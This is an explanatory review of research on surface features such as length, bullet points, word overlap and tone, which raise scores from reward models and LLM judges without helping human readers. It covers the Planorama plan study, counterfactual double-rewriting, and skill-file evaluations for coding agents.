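# Surface features that language-model readers reward but that do not help human readers

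## Model readers, human readers and surface features

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write answers, summaries and instructions. Other language models are now the first readers of much of this writing. They grade a text, rank it against alternatives or follow it to carry out a task, and developers use the results to pick answers and to train the next version of the model that wrote the text. A *model reader* is a language model that grades a text or has to use it, and whose verdict or success serves as a score.

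Some properties of a text can raise the score a language model gives it without helping human readers. Candidates include length, bullet points, words repeated from the question and a confident tone. A text *helps* only if its readers measurably understand more or can do more with it, whether or not they like it. Finding out whether a property helps therefore requires testing people.

Instructions for resetting a home router make a convenient (invented) example. One version has two sentences:

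> With the router plugged in, hold down the reset button on the back with a paperclip for ten seconds, until the power light blinks. Wait two minutes for it to restart, then join the network named on the label underneath, using the password printed beside it.

The other has twelve bullets:

- Check that the router is plugged in.
- Turn to the back of the router.
- Find the reset button.
- Take a paperclip.
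- Press the button with the paperclip.
- Hold it down for ten seconds.
- Check that the power light is blinking.
- Release the button.
- Wait two minutes for the restart.
- Find the label underneath the router.
- Choose the network named on the label.
- Enter the password printed beside it.

Both versions ask for the same actions in the same order.

### Models whose verdict counts

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, the reader is a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train the reward model to score individual answers, with higher scores for the sort of answer people picked. A training procedure then adjusts the writing model towards higher-scoring answers. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, object that such a score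 combines many qualities into one number and comes with no explanation.

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that a developer asks to score one text or choose between two, without training it specially for the task. The order of the two texts can affect the choice, so in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o each pair in both orders and recorded a tie unless it picked the same text both times.

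A *rubric* breaks the judgment up into a list of weighted criteria, which an LLM judge checks one by one. Chen and colleagues distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic ones, where each criterion allows only a yes or a no. Part of the attraction is that a program can check an answer in mathematics or code, but not a piece of medical advice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula for turning the judge's verdicts into a training reward:

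$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \,[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and the bracket is 1 if the judge returns True for criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault. If the judge returns True for it, the numerator falls and the denominator does not change.

Suppose a rubric for the router gives 5 points for the holding time, 3 for the sign that the reset has worked and 2 for how to reconnect. The bulleted version and the two-sentence version both score 10 out of 10. If the rubric also gives 2 points for presenting the steps one at a time, the bullets score 12 out of 12 and the sentences score 10 out of 12, or 0.83. The two texts have the same content, so the difference in score comes entirely from a criterion about form. Real rubrics contain such criteria. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan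 and colleagues, 2026), a judge marks instruction files on at most ten points, including the order of the instructions, the completeness of the documentation and a "professional tone" free of hedging.

Zhang and colleagues found that a more accurate judge does not necessarily train a better writer. When they replaced true-or-false verdicts with marks from 0 to 10, the stronger of their two judges trained better-scoring writers in seven of eight comparisons, although its accuracy fell in all four settings where they measured it. The likely reason is that finer marks separate answers that a yes or no leaves tied, and a training method that compares answers with one another learns nothing from ties. The writers may not be better for human readers, because larger models supplied both the correct verdicts and the final scores, and no person read the answers.

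A model can also serve as a reader by acting on the text. In *WST* (2025), a "teacher" model writes instructions for a problem and a "student" model uses them to attempt it. The reward is positive only if the student does better than its average over ten attempts without the instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) instead bases the teacher's reward on the probabilities the student assigns to the words of a known solution. An explanation that merely repeated the solution could raise those probabilities without teaching anything, so a second part of the reward favors explanations whose every step is plausible to a student that has only the question.

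The same idea works for coding agents, models that edit and test software over many steps. Developers give them "skills", plain text files of advice that an agent loads before or during its work. In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) ran one agent on each task twice, once with a skill file and once with an empty one, and compared the two runs.

### What one can measure

With two kinds of reader, and two things to ask of each, there are four measurements to take on the router instructions.

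*Judged helpfulness* is a model's assessment of a text it has read but not used, either a reward model's score for each version or an LLM judge's choice between versions. *Model task success* is how well a model performs a task when it has the text. A language model cannot physically reset a router, but it can operate a simulated one or answer questions about how long to press the reset button and what to do next.

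*Human preference* is which version people choose or rate higher after reading both. To measure *human task success*, an experimenter has to give people a router to reset and record how many get back online and how long they take. Each person should get only one version, chosen at random, because anyone who has reset the router once already knows how. Balepur and colleagues took all four measurements on the same texts, which were step-by-step plans for answering questions.

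A document's score can rise without making the document more useful, even when no person is involved. In a preliminary run, Kozyrev and colleagues used an optimiser to revise skill files, guided by scores of the file alone. On tasks kept aside for testing, a score that counts verifiable facts about the software rose from 0.18 to 0.49, and a score for completeness and practical tone rose from 0.30 to 0.39. An agent using the fact-rich file produced no code change within its limit of fourteen turns. With the file optimised for completeness and tone, it solved one task of six, compared with two when it used the generic checklist from which the search had begun. Six tasks is a very small sample.

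Experts can also approve of a text that does not clearly help a model complete tasks. A maintainer of one of the software projects that Kozyrev and colleagues studied read a skill file from their main experiment and was willing to take it as a draft and polish it. The agent solved 15 of 23 test tasks with that file and 14 without it, a difference well within chance.

Different ways of grading a document also disagree. Kevin and colleagues scored 145 skill files with about fifty fixed rules and with an LLM judge, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This means that "quality on the page" depends heavily on who or what is grading. The weak correlation doesn't show that the files were bad, since most passed both checks and skill files usually improved agents' results in live trials.

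### What counts as a surface feature

A *surface feature* is a property of a text that can change while its claims and instructions stay the same. For example, a writer can choose between "the house that the contractors built" and "the house that was built by the contractors", or between "bottling whiskey" and "putting whiskey in a bottle". In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested for such features by translating language models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning roughly fixed but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have expressed the same content without it. The method is limited because translation tends towards common phrasing whatever the source, and because translating sentence by sentence cannot test how a whole text is arranged.

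The definition has to be applied by hand to larger features, and some, such as headings, are hard to classify. A heading is a surface feature only if the relations between the parts of the text stay the same when it is removed. The heading "Restarting the router" above the first nine bullets does not change what a reader should believe or do, but "If the light does not blink" above the last four makes unconditional instructions conditional. In an argument, moving a paragraph under the heading "Objections" can turn a premise into a claim the writer rejects.

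An added intermediate step is harder to classify. Adding "Release the button" after an instruction to hold it for ten seconds only spells out what the instruction already involves, so it can count as a surface change. But if a solution goes straight from 3*x* + 6 = 15 to *x* = 3, inserting 3*x* = 9 adds content, even though it follows from the line above, because the new statement could itself be wrong and a struggling pupil may have been unable to supply it. If an experiment lengthens explanations by adding such steps and people do better, it has not shown that length helps, because the added content could explain the improvement.

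Most hedges are not surface features, because they change the claim. "The light will probably blink" is a weaker claim than "the light will blink", and someone whose light stays dark should react differently to each. "It is worth noting that the light will blink" is longer but no less certain. Confident tone is therefore a surface feature only when the manner changes and the stated odds do not, which covers few cases. Studies that replace "might" with "will" also change the stated odds. Similarly, replacing "any device" with a list of phones, tablets and laptops may leave the instruction unchanged, but adding an item that the general phrase did not cover makes a new claim.

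Graders reward these features because each one tends to accompany a quality worth having and is easier to detect than the quality itself. Length suggests information, since a text with more to convey usually needs more words. Formatting suggests organisation, words repeated from the question suggest relevance, a confident tone suggests knowledge, exhaustive enumeration suggests completeness, and dense technical wording suggests precision. Graders go wrong when a text has the feature without the quality. Kevin and colleagues give an example from their fixed rules, one of which checks for error-handling vocabulary. The instruction "handle errors appropriately" passes because it contains the right words, but it does not tell the reader what to do when an error occurs.

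Two numbers describe how much a reader relies on a surface feature. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a reader prefers the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which a model's preference differs from that of the human majority. If a model picks the bulleted version in 80 pairs of 100 and most people pick it in 50, the model's skew is 80 percent and its miscalibration is at least 30 percent. Both numbers measure preference rather than helpfulness, so a perfectly calibrated model could still favour texts that do not help anybody. How much a skew matters depends on *selection pressure*, which is how strongly a training or sampling procedure favours high-scoring texts. Keeping the best of a hundred drafts exerts far more pressure than keeping the better of two. Long training on the score also exerts strong pressure, and can make a favoured feature common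 in everything the trained model writes.

### Why the two readers may differ

Most current language models rely on a mechanism called *attention*. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) describes how, at each position in a text, the model scores every earlier position, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what those positions contain. The whole text stays available throughout. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that this memory can cover tens of thousands of words, or even millions, and does not decay with time. People build up a picture of the meaning while the words themselves fade from memory.

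Models and people respond differently to some texts. When a passage is repeated, a model can predict its words with a probability close to one. People predict them less well, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out who ate the malt, and model probabilities do not capture how much they slow down at "ate". Readers also stumble over "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. Model probabilities suggest only mild difficulty with that sentence, possibly because models can keep several readings open at once.

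Models also have more knowledge to draw on than human readers. Oh and Linzen compare the 15 trillion words used to train Meta's Llama 3 with the 100 million at most that a typical English-speaking child has encountered by the age of twelve. An unexplained name or technical term that stops a person may cause a model very little difficulty. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their account preliminary, because most of the reading data come from ordinary prose, without controlled changes to what readers have to remember. The evidence also concerns predicting words, which is a different task from following instructions.

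A language model can have access to every word of a text and still use the words incorrectly. Gong gave fifteen models a standard memory test, in which the reader sees a stream of letters and must report whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of places back. The models got worse as the distance grew, as people do. With a distance of two, they typically accepted 79 percent of decoys (the right letter, one place off) and only 4 percent of other wrong letters. On most of the matches they missed, attention had found the correct position, but the content of other letters then corrupted the answer. Blurring those other letters inside the model improved performance in 42 of 43 conditions. The models were small by present standards, at 14 billion parameters or fewer, but *Unable to Forget* (2025) also finds that the limit depends on how well a model resists interference, independent of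 how much text it can take in. A model might well mix up the holding times in a router guide that listed slightly different ones for five similar devices, too.

Length can also hinder an agent. In the preliminary run by Kozyrev and colleagues, one file contained a full map of the software project, meant to save the agent from exploring. The agent spent its limited turns reading the map and produced no code change. A model that only has to grade a text has no such limit, and can read twelve hundred bullets without tiring or neglecting another task.

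A person with a dead router has less memory, time and patience to spare than a language model, but the shorter version may not suit them better. Its first sentence covers the button, the paperclip, the ten seconds and the light, and somebody crouching behind a cabinet may have to read it twice. The bullets let them do one thing and look back, but they have to find their place among twelve lines, several of which no adult needs. Existing knowledge of human memory doesn't settle which problem is worse, but testing both versions on people with routers would.

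## Four measurements of the same plans

Balepur and colleagues ran such a test on step-by-step plans for answering questions. On Planorama, a website they built for the test, 126 people answered 300 questions using plans that language models had written, with two rival plans for each question. A model also had to follow the same plans, and seven models only judged them. A developer choosing between two texts usually has to rely on people's votes, a model's verdict or an agent's results. On Planorama's plans, none of these identified the text that worked better for people much more often than chance.

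### How people and models used the plans

Half the questions are arithmetic word problems, and half are trivia questions that need several facts in a row, such as how many stars are on the flag of the country where the spouse of the performer of "Wrecking Ball" is a citizen. One plan for that question has four steps: find the performer, identify the spouse, find the spouse's country and count the stars on its flag. The other plan has three steps and starts with an odd one, which is to find a song by a known artist that matches the release timeline of "Wrecking Ball".

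GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B and Llama-3 405B wrote the plans. They were instructed to write two to ten brief steps without revealing the answer or any intermediate result. The two plans for each question were meant to differ in strategy, level of detail or number of steps. Most were short, with an average of about three steps.

Most participants first saw both plans for a question and voted for the one they expected to make them faster and more accurate, or voted for a tie. The website then gave them one of the two plans at random. It showed the plan one step at a time, with a box for an intermediate answer, and supplied a calculator for maths or a search tool for trivia. People had three minutes and could try again after a mistake, but only a correct first answer counted as accurate. They earned course credit or a dollar a question, and the twelve best performers each got an extra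 $50. The study collected 5,584 votes and 4,388 attempts, with seven to nine attempts per plan.

The agent was GPT-4o. For each step, it repeatedly wrote down its reasoning, called the calculator or the search tool, and read the result until it submitted an answer. It also saw the steps one at a time. In a separate role as judge, GPT-4o read both plans and picked the one it predicted would help a human answer more accurately and quickly. Six reward models, all high on a public ranking, scored each plan, and the plan a model scored higher counted as its preference.

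### One score from accuracy and time

In this study, a plan is helpful if it gets people to the right answer quickly and on the first try. Raw averages would measure this poorly because each person can use only one of the two plans for a question. Each plan therefore has its own small group of users, and one group may happen to be better at arithmetic.

Balepur and colleagues correct for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to work out from one set of answers both how hard each exam question is and how able each candidate is. A question counts as hard if able candidates get it wrong, and a candidate counts as able if they get hard questions right. On Planorama, each combination of a question and a plan plays the part of an exam question. The chance that person $j$ answers correctly with combination $i$ is

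$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the combination, and $\gamma_i$ sets how sharply the chance of success changes with skill. A second formula covers the time people take when they answer correctly. The logarithm of that time, in seconds, has the average

$$\mu + \gamma_i(\beta_i - \theta_j)$$

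so people need longer when the difficulty exceeds their skill. (The full model also rescales $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately for accuracy and for time.)

For example, suppose a person has a skill of 1, $\gamma$ is 1, and $\mu$ is 3.5, which corresponds to 33 seconds. With a plan of difficulty 0, this person has a 73 percent chance of being right and typically takes 12 seconds. With a plan of difficulty 1, the chance is 50 percent and the typical time is 33 seconds. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so any difference in difficulty comes only from the plans, and the plan with the lower difficulty helps people more. The same calculation, done separately on the agent's runs, shows which plan works better for the agent.

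A single score that combines accuracy and time hides trade-offs. A plan that makes people slower but more accurate can score the same as one that makes them faster but less accurate, so the study also compares the plans on accuracy alone and on time alone.

### Which measurement finds the plan that helps

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each measurement picks the plan that helps people more, the plan that works better for the agent, and the plan that most people voted for. Ties count as half.

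| Measurement | Helps people: maths | Helps people: trivia | Works for agent: maths | Works for agent: trivia | People's vote: maths | People's vote: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's vote | 52.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 49.0 | – | – |
| Agent's success | 57.3 | 62.7 | – | – | 55.3 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.3 | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| QRM | 56.0 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
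| GRM | 54.7 | 51.3 | 38.7 | 40.7 | 53.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork | 51.3 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron | 60.0 | 50.7 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 54.0 | 59.7 |
| InternLM2 | 57.3 | 52.7 | 41.3 | 38.0 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| ArmoRM | 56.7 | 52.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 56.7 | 59.7 |

No measure picks the plan that is more helpful to people more than 63 percent of the time. The agent's success is the best predictor in trivia, and Nemotron, one of the reward models, is the best in maths. People's votes are among the worst predictors in maths, and GPT-4o as judge does slightly better than the voters in both subjects. Tossing a coin for each of the 150 questions in a subject would give a result between about 42 and 58 percent nineteen times in twenty. Fifteen of the eighteen figures for helping people fall in that range.

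Noise in the measurements may explain some of the shortfall. Suppose one plan would lead 70 percent of people to the right answer and the other 60 percent. With nine people on each, the better plan comes out ahead only about two times in three, counting ties as half, so even a perfect judge would appear to get a third of such pairs wrong. The recorded times add information and raise the score a perfect judge could get, though it is hard to tell by how much. The better plans clearly beat the worse ones on average, as Balepur and colleagues point out, but that does not rule this out, because they sorted the plans into better and worse by those same results, which would produce a gap even between identical plans.

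Comparing people who got the plan they had voted for with people who got the one they had rejected mostly avoids this problem. The website assigned plans at random, and the two groups were about equally accurate and fast. This comparison averages over many attempts and doesn't require knowing which plan in any given pair is better. The result also rules out the idea that people disagree only because each knows which plan suits them.

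Overall, the plans seem to help. People who used one were faster and more accurate than people who chose to write their own, and the agent did better with a plan than without. Both comparisons are flawed, because people decided whether to go without a plan and the questions were ones that GPT-4o had already got wrong unaided.

### What the votes and verdicts respond to

Balepur and colleagues measured five features of each plan: the number of steps, the average words per step, its word overlap with the question, the variety of its vocabulary (distinct words divided by all words), and its Flesch readability, on which a higher score means easier text. They then used linear regression to predict the outcome of each pair from the differences in these features between its two plans. A positive coefficient means that the plan with more of a feature tends to do better when the other four features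 are equal. "Judged helpfulness" here combines the choices of GPT-4o and the six reward models.

| Feature | Human preference | Judged helpfulness | Human task success | Model task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths** | | | | |
| Steps | −0.12 (0.00) | 0.013 (0.68) | −0.01 (0.92) | 0.01 (0.91) |
| Words per step | −0.02 (0.00) | −0.01 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.83) | 0.00 (0.99) |
| Overlap with question | 0.19 (0.79) | 0.66 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.81) | 0.16 (0.78) |
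| Word variety | −0.60 (0.00) | −1.03 (0.00) | −0.54 (0.45) | 0.85 (0.12) |
| Readability | 0.00 (0.50) | 0.00 (0.18) | −0.01 (0.44) | 0.00 (0.56) |
| Adjusted R² | 0.123 | 0.371 | −0.017 | 0.004 |
| **Trivia** | | | | |
| Steps | −0.08 (0.00) | 0.17 (0.00) | −0.20 (0.02) | −0.19 (0.02) |
| Words per step | −0.04 (0.00) | −0.03 (0.00) | −0.07 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.33) |
| Overlap with question | 0.30 (0.00) | 0.50 (0.00) | 0.41 (0.36) | −0.26 (0.52) |
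| Word variety | −0.23 (0.29) | −0.18 (0.47) | −0.09 (0.90) | −0.97 (0.15) |
| Readability | 0.00 (0.52) | 0.00 (0.76) | −0.01 (0.01) | 0.00 (0.86) |
| Adjusted R² | 0.137 | 0.578 | 0.052 | 0.031 |

The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of a coefficient at least that far from zero if the feature made no difference. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation that the five features explain together, minus a correction for the number of features, so it can fall slightly below zero. Votes and task success are on different scales, so the signs of their coefficients are comparable but the sizes are not.

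Five crude counts explain 37 percent of the variation in the models' choices in maths and 58 percent in trivia. They explain far less of people's votes, and at most about 5 percent of anybody's success. The contrast is probably a little exaggerated, because the pooled choices of seven models that mostly agree contain much less noise than the results of nine people, and no formula can predict noise. Even so, counting steps and matching words largely reproduces the models' choices, so those choices don't depend much on whether a plan works.

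The clearest conflict is over the number of steps in trivia plans. Models favour the plan with more steps, but people vote against it, and both people and the agent do worse with it. In maths, the models' choices have no clear relation to the number of steps. Balepur and colleagues say that models prefer more steps in general, but the coefficients support this only for trivia.

In both subjects, models also favour plans that share more words with the question, as voters do in trivia, but this overlap has no clear relation to anyone's success. In maths, people and models both favour plans with a less varied vocabulary, perhaps because a run of steps like "find x, find y" looks well organised, but nobody clearly does better with these plans either. In trivia, however, models prefer shorter steps, which did go with better results for people.

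Readability has no clear effect on votes or verdicts, but in trivia people did better with plans that the readability formula rates as harder to read. Balepur and colleagues suspect that these plans were more specific. If so, people benefited from the specific content, which happened to need longer words.

These findings about success are tentative. Four of the twenty coefficients for human and model task success have p-values below 0.05, all of them in trivia, and chance alone would produce about one. The maths questions provide no evidence that any of the five features helps or harms success.

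The two plans in a pair also often follow different strategies, so these features are not purely matters of form. Balepur and colleagues read all 129 pairs in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from. Voters preferred a plan with a single search, but when a participant tried it, the search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the job into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer right. Here the extra step made the plan work. Only an experiment that changes the number of steps but keeps the strategy the same can separate the effect of step count from the effect of strategy.

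In another pair, the question gives a basketball player's total points over 15 games, along with her free throws and two-pointers per game, and asks how many three-pointers she averaged. Most people preferred the plan that takes the familiar approach of finding her total from three-pointers over the season and dividing at the end. People who used it got the right answer 30 percent of the time. The other plan starts by working out her points per game, which keeps the numbers small, and everyone who used it got the right answer.

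The steps were usually correct, even in bad plans. In 100 failed attempts with some of the least helpful plans, the most common problem was that a person or the agent carried out a valid step wrongly. One participant had to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six instead of seven. A grader that checked every step for errors would have approved most of these plans.

The website may also have made extra steps more burdensome than they would be on paper. People voted on complete plans but used them one step at a time, with a box to fill in at each. Every extra step meant another screen, and nobody could look ahead or skip what they already knew. The twelve router instructions would be a different experience on a sheet of paper. Because its plans had about three steps, the study also provides little evidence about long documents.

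### Texts that models judge well and use badly

A reward model's choice is a poor guide even to what works for models. On Planorama, reward models pick the plan that works better for the agent only 35 to 43 percent of the time. In trivia, always choosing the plan that Nemotron rejected would have been right in 65 percent of pairs. The six reward models' results are not independent, since their choices match in 73 to 91 percent of pairs, but most of the results are too far below 50 percent to be explained by chance.

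The regression offers a partial explanation for the trivia results, where the judges favour additional steps and the agent does worse with them. The agent has to carry out each additional step, submit an answer and pass that answer on, which takes time and gives it another chance to make a mistake, while a judge only has to read the step. A feature can therefore raise the rating a model gives a text and also make the text harder for a model to use, even when the same model does both, as GPT-4o does here.

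Time accounts for much of this gap, at least for GPT-4o. When Balepur and colleagues compare plans on accuracy alone, GPT-4o as judge picks the plan that makes GPT-4o as agent more accurate in 62 percent of maths pairs and 67 percent of trivia pairs. On time alone, it picks the faster plan in 45 and 52 percent. The judge's choices therefore predict the agent's accuracy somewhat but barely predict its speed. The regression uses the combined score, so it can't show whether additional steps made the agent less accurate or only slower.

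GPT-4o and these reward models date from 2024. Agents' skill files allow a similar comparison with newer models, although the results don't measure the effect on human readers. A skill file can look sensible and still do harm. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), five models each turned agents' past attempts at tasks into skill files, which the same agents then used on new tasks. Across 150 combinations of writer, agent and type of task, a quarter of the files made the agent worse. Models that were good at a task were not necessarily good at writing skill files for it. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 solved the most without any file, yet its files were the least useful on average. It gained 4 points from the file it wrote for itself and almost 15 from one by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much lighter model.

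Quality scores don't always identify useful skill files. *SkillCorpus* (2026) describes 96,401 skill files, each with a quality score that combines three separate marks. On every benchmark where agents used such files, the correlation between this score and the pass rate on individual tasks was between −0.10 and 0.10. The test may miss a modest benefit, because pass rates also depend on task difficulty, which can vary far more than file quality.

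In *SkillEval*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better predictions without asking a model for a verdict. They gave a small language model pairs of skill files in which one file was weaker in a single respect, such as how clearly it specified inputs and outputs. They recorded the numbers the model computed internally as it read each file and averaged the differences between the good and weak versions. The average gives a direction in the model's internal space, and a new file scores higher the further it lies in that direction. To keep irrelevant properties such as length and formatting from influencing the score, they subtracted the part of each difference that pointed in a direction associated with those properties.

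Five of these scores each correlated at about 0.78 with how much a file improved the pass rate of an agent running GPT-5.5. A model's internal response to a text can evidently carry information about how useful the text is. But the sample included the weakened files, and telling a good file from a damaged one is easier than ranking two serious attempts. The five scores also performed almost identically, and combining them lowered the correlation to 0.72, so they may all be measuring one general quality.

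Ordinary LLM judges can do well too. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) had a judge mark skill files on five weighted criteria without seeing any results. It ranked finished files in the same order as their test results in 108 of 126 pairs, or 86 percent, far better than anything on Planorama. The criteria probably explain much of this accuracy. Clarity and brevity together counted for only 10 percent, while the heaviest criterion, at 30 percent, was whether a file describes a reusable procedure or hard-codes the details of particular tasks. Piao and colleagues found hard-coded details in many of the files that failed on new tasks.

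The same judge was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. In one run, an automatic method for improving skill files added general checks, such as verifying that all the required files were present, and the agent's success on new tasks rose by 10 points. Seven rounds later, the method told the agent to create a summary file for every task instead of only when a task required one, and success fell by 5 points. The judge predicted that both edits would do harm. Methods that improve a text step by step must judge each edit, and one that relied on this judge would have rejected the edit that raised success by 10 points.

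## How the effect of one feature is isolated

On Planorama, plans with more steps often also followed a different strategy, so the effect of the extra steps cannot be isolated from the results. The same problem affects every comparison of ordinary texts. Longer answers contain more of nearly everything, including facts, examples, bullets, hedges and words from the question. If a language model gives longer answers higher scores, any of these could be the reason.

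Researchers can isolate the effect of one feature by having a model rewrite an answer so that the feature changes and the rest stays nearly the same. They then ask models and people to choose between the two versions. In these tests, models choose long, vague or technical answers more often than people do, while both favour list-like structure about equally.

### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose a reward model gives a router guide one point for every correct fact and ignores bullets completely. In some collection of guides, those with bullets contain six facts on average and those in prose contain four. The obvious way to measure the effect of bullets is to subtract one average score from the other:

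$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = E[R \mid W=1] - E[R \mid W=0] = 6 - 4 = 2$$

Here $R$ is the reward, and $W$ is 1 for guides with bullets and 0 for the rest. Bullets seem to earn two points, although removing them from a guide would cost it nothing. Collecting a million more guides would only make the wrong answer more precise. The quantity one actually wants is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE} = E[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0))]$$

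where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same guide with and without bullets. In this example it is zero. The trouble is that each guide in the collection exists in only one of the two versions.

Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't separate the effect of one feature from the effects of others that vary with it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models. The 1,396 raters each saw up to four answers to the same prompt at a time. Among answers shown together, length, formatting and the language of refusal were at least as strongly associated with ratings as measures designed to capture what people had said they cared about, such as factual content. But someone who rates a long answer above a short one may like the extra words or the extra information, and the ratings can't be used to tell which.

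Features can also be correlated in unexpected directions. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a quarrel on Reddit and been judged at fault by other users. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. A grader that penalised undeserved agreement would therefore appear to reward length.

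Statistical adjustment is one possible remedy. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes a feature's "natural" effect, which includes the effect of everything that usually comes with it, from its isolated effect, which is the effect when the rest of the language follows the same distribution whether or not the feature is present. To estimate the isolated effect, the method describes the rest of each text numerically and adjusts for that description. Anything the description omits can still bias the result. A fuller description omits less, but it also makes comparable texts harder to find. For example, many router guides with and without bullets have the same length, but far fewer also match in their facts, order, tone and vocabulary.

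### Rewriting an answer twice

Counterfactual rewriting creates a version of an answer with one feature added. Given a question $x$ and an ordinary answer $y$, a language model rewrites $y$ following an instruction such as "Make the answer longer and change nothing else." The rewritten answer is $y^+$.

Comparing $y^+$ directly with $y$ may not isolate the feature's effect, because rewriting also makes other changes. For instance, GPT-4o tends to correct spelling mistakes even when instructed to leave everything else alone, so $y^+$ may score higher than $y$ because of its spelling.

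Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore have the model rewrite $y^+$ again, this time to remove the feature. Call this version $y^-$. Both versions have now passed through the rewriting model, so both should have corrected spelling. The original answer drops out, and the estimate is the average over many answers of

$$\delta = R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)$$

For answers that have the feature to begin with, the order is reversed: the model removes it first and then puts it back.

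Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method by measuring whether beginning a film review with a vowel changes its reward-model score. Presumably it has no effect. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these, opening with "It wsa great", scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel and left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate and the naive comparison of reviews with and without an opening vowel both became more misleading as the share of misspelt words rose. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

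The choice of method also affects the results for real features. On several leading reward models of 2024, the naive comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

The traces cancel under two assumptions. First, rewriting must leave the same kinds of traces whether it adds the feature or removes it. Second, the reward model must score those traces separately from the feature, so that corrected spelling, for example, raises the score of a long answer as much as that of a short one. The first assumption is harder to satisfy when the feature is length, because a model has to find something to add when it lengthens an answer and choose what to cut when it shortens one.

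Even when both assumptions hold, only the average of $\delta$ is guaranteed to be right. Many studies instead report the percentage of cases in which $\delta$ is positive. Random differences between the two rewrites don't cancel in this percentage and tend to pull it towards 50, which understates a strong preference.

Rewriting also requires someone to name the feature in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to generate candidate features. The method produced possible reasons for the scores a reward model had given to 50 pairs of answers, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and grouped those that passed into six suspected biases. These were more specific than "length" or "confidence", which makes them easier to turn into rewriting instructions.

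### Skew and miscalibration on ten pairs

Once the pairs exist, a model scores both versions and people say which they prefer. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the model's score for the version of pair $i$ with more of the feature, minus its score for the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most people prefer the version with more of the feature, and 0 if they prefer the other. For $N$ pairs,

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\Delta s_i > 0]$$

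$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Here are ten invented pairs of router guides, each with a longer and a shorter version.

| Pair | Longer minus shorter score | Votes for longer, of 3 | Model picks | Majority picks | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | 3 | longer | longer | |
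| 2 | +0.4 | 1 | longer | shorter | yes |
| 3 | +2.0 | 0 | longer | shorter | yes |
| 4 | −0.3 | 2 | shorter | longer | yes |
| 5 | +0.1 | 2 | longer | longer | |
| 6 | +0.8 | 1 | longer | shorter | yes |
| 7 | −1.1 | 0 | shorter | shorter | |
| 8 | +0.6 | 1 | longer | shorter | yes |
| 9 | −0.5 | 1 | shorter | shorter | |
| 10 | +1.5 | 2 | longer | longer | |

The model picks the longer version in seven of the ten pairs, so its skew is 70 percent. People's skew is 40 percent. The model and the people disagree in five pairs, so the model's miscalibration is 50 percent. In pair 4, people pick the longer version and the model picks the shorter one. The other four disagreements go the other way, so pair 4 cancels one of them when the skews are subtracted, which leaves a gap of only 30 points.

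Neither number depends on how strong a preference is. Pair 5, with a difference of 0.1, counts as much towards skew as pair 3, with a difference of 2.0.

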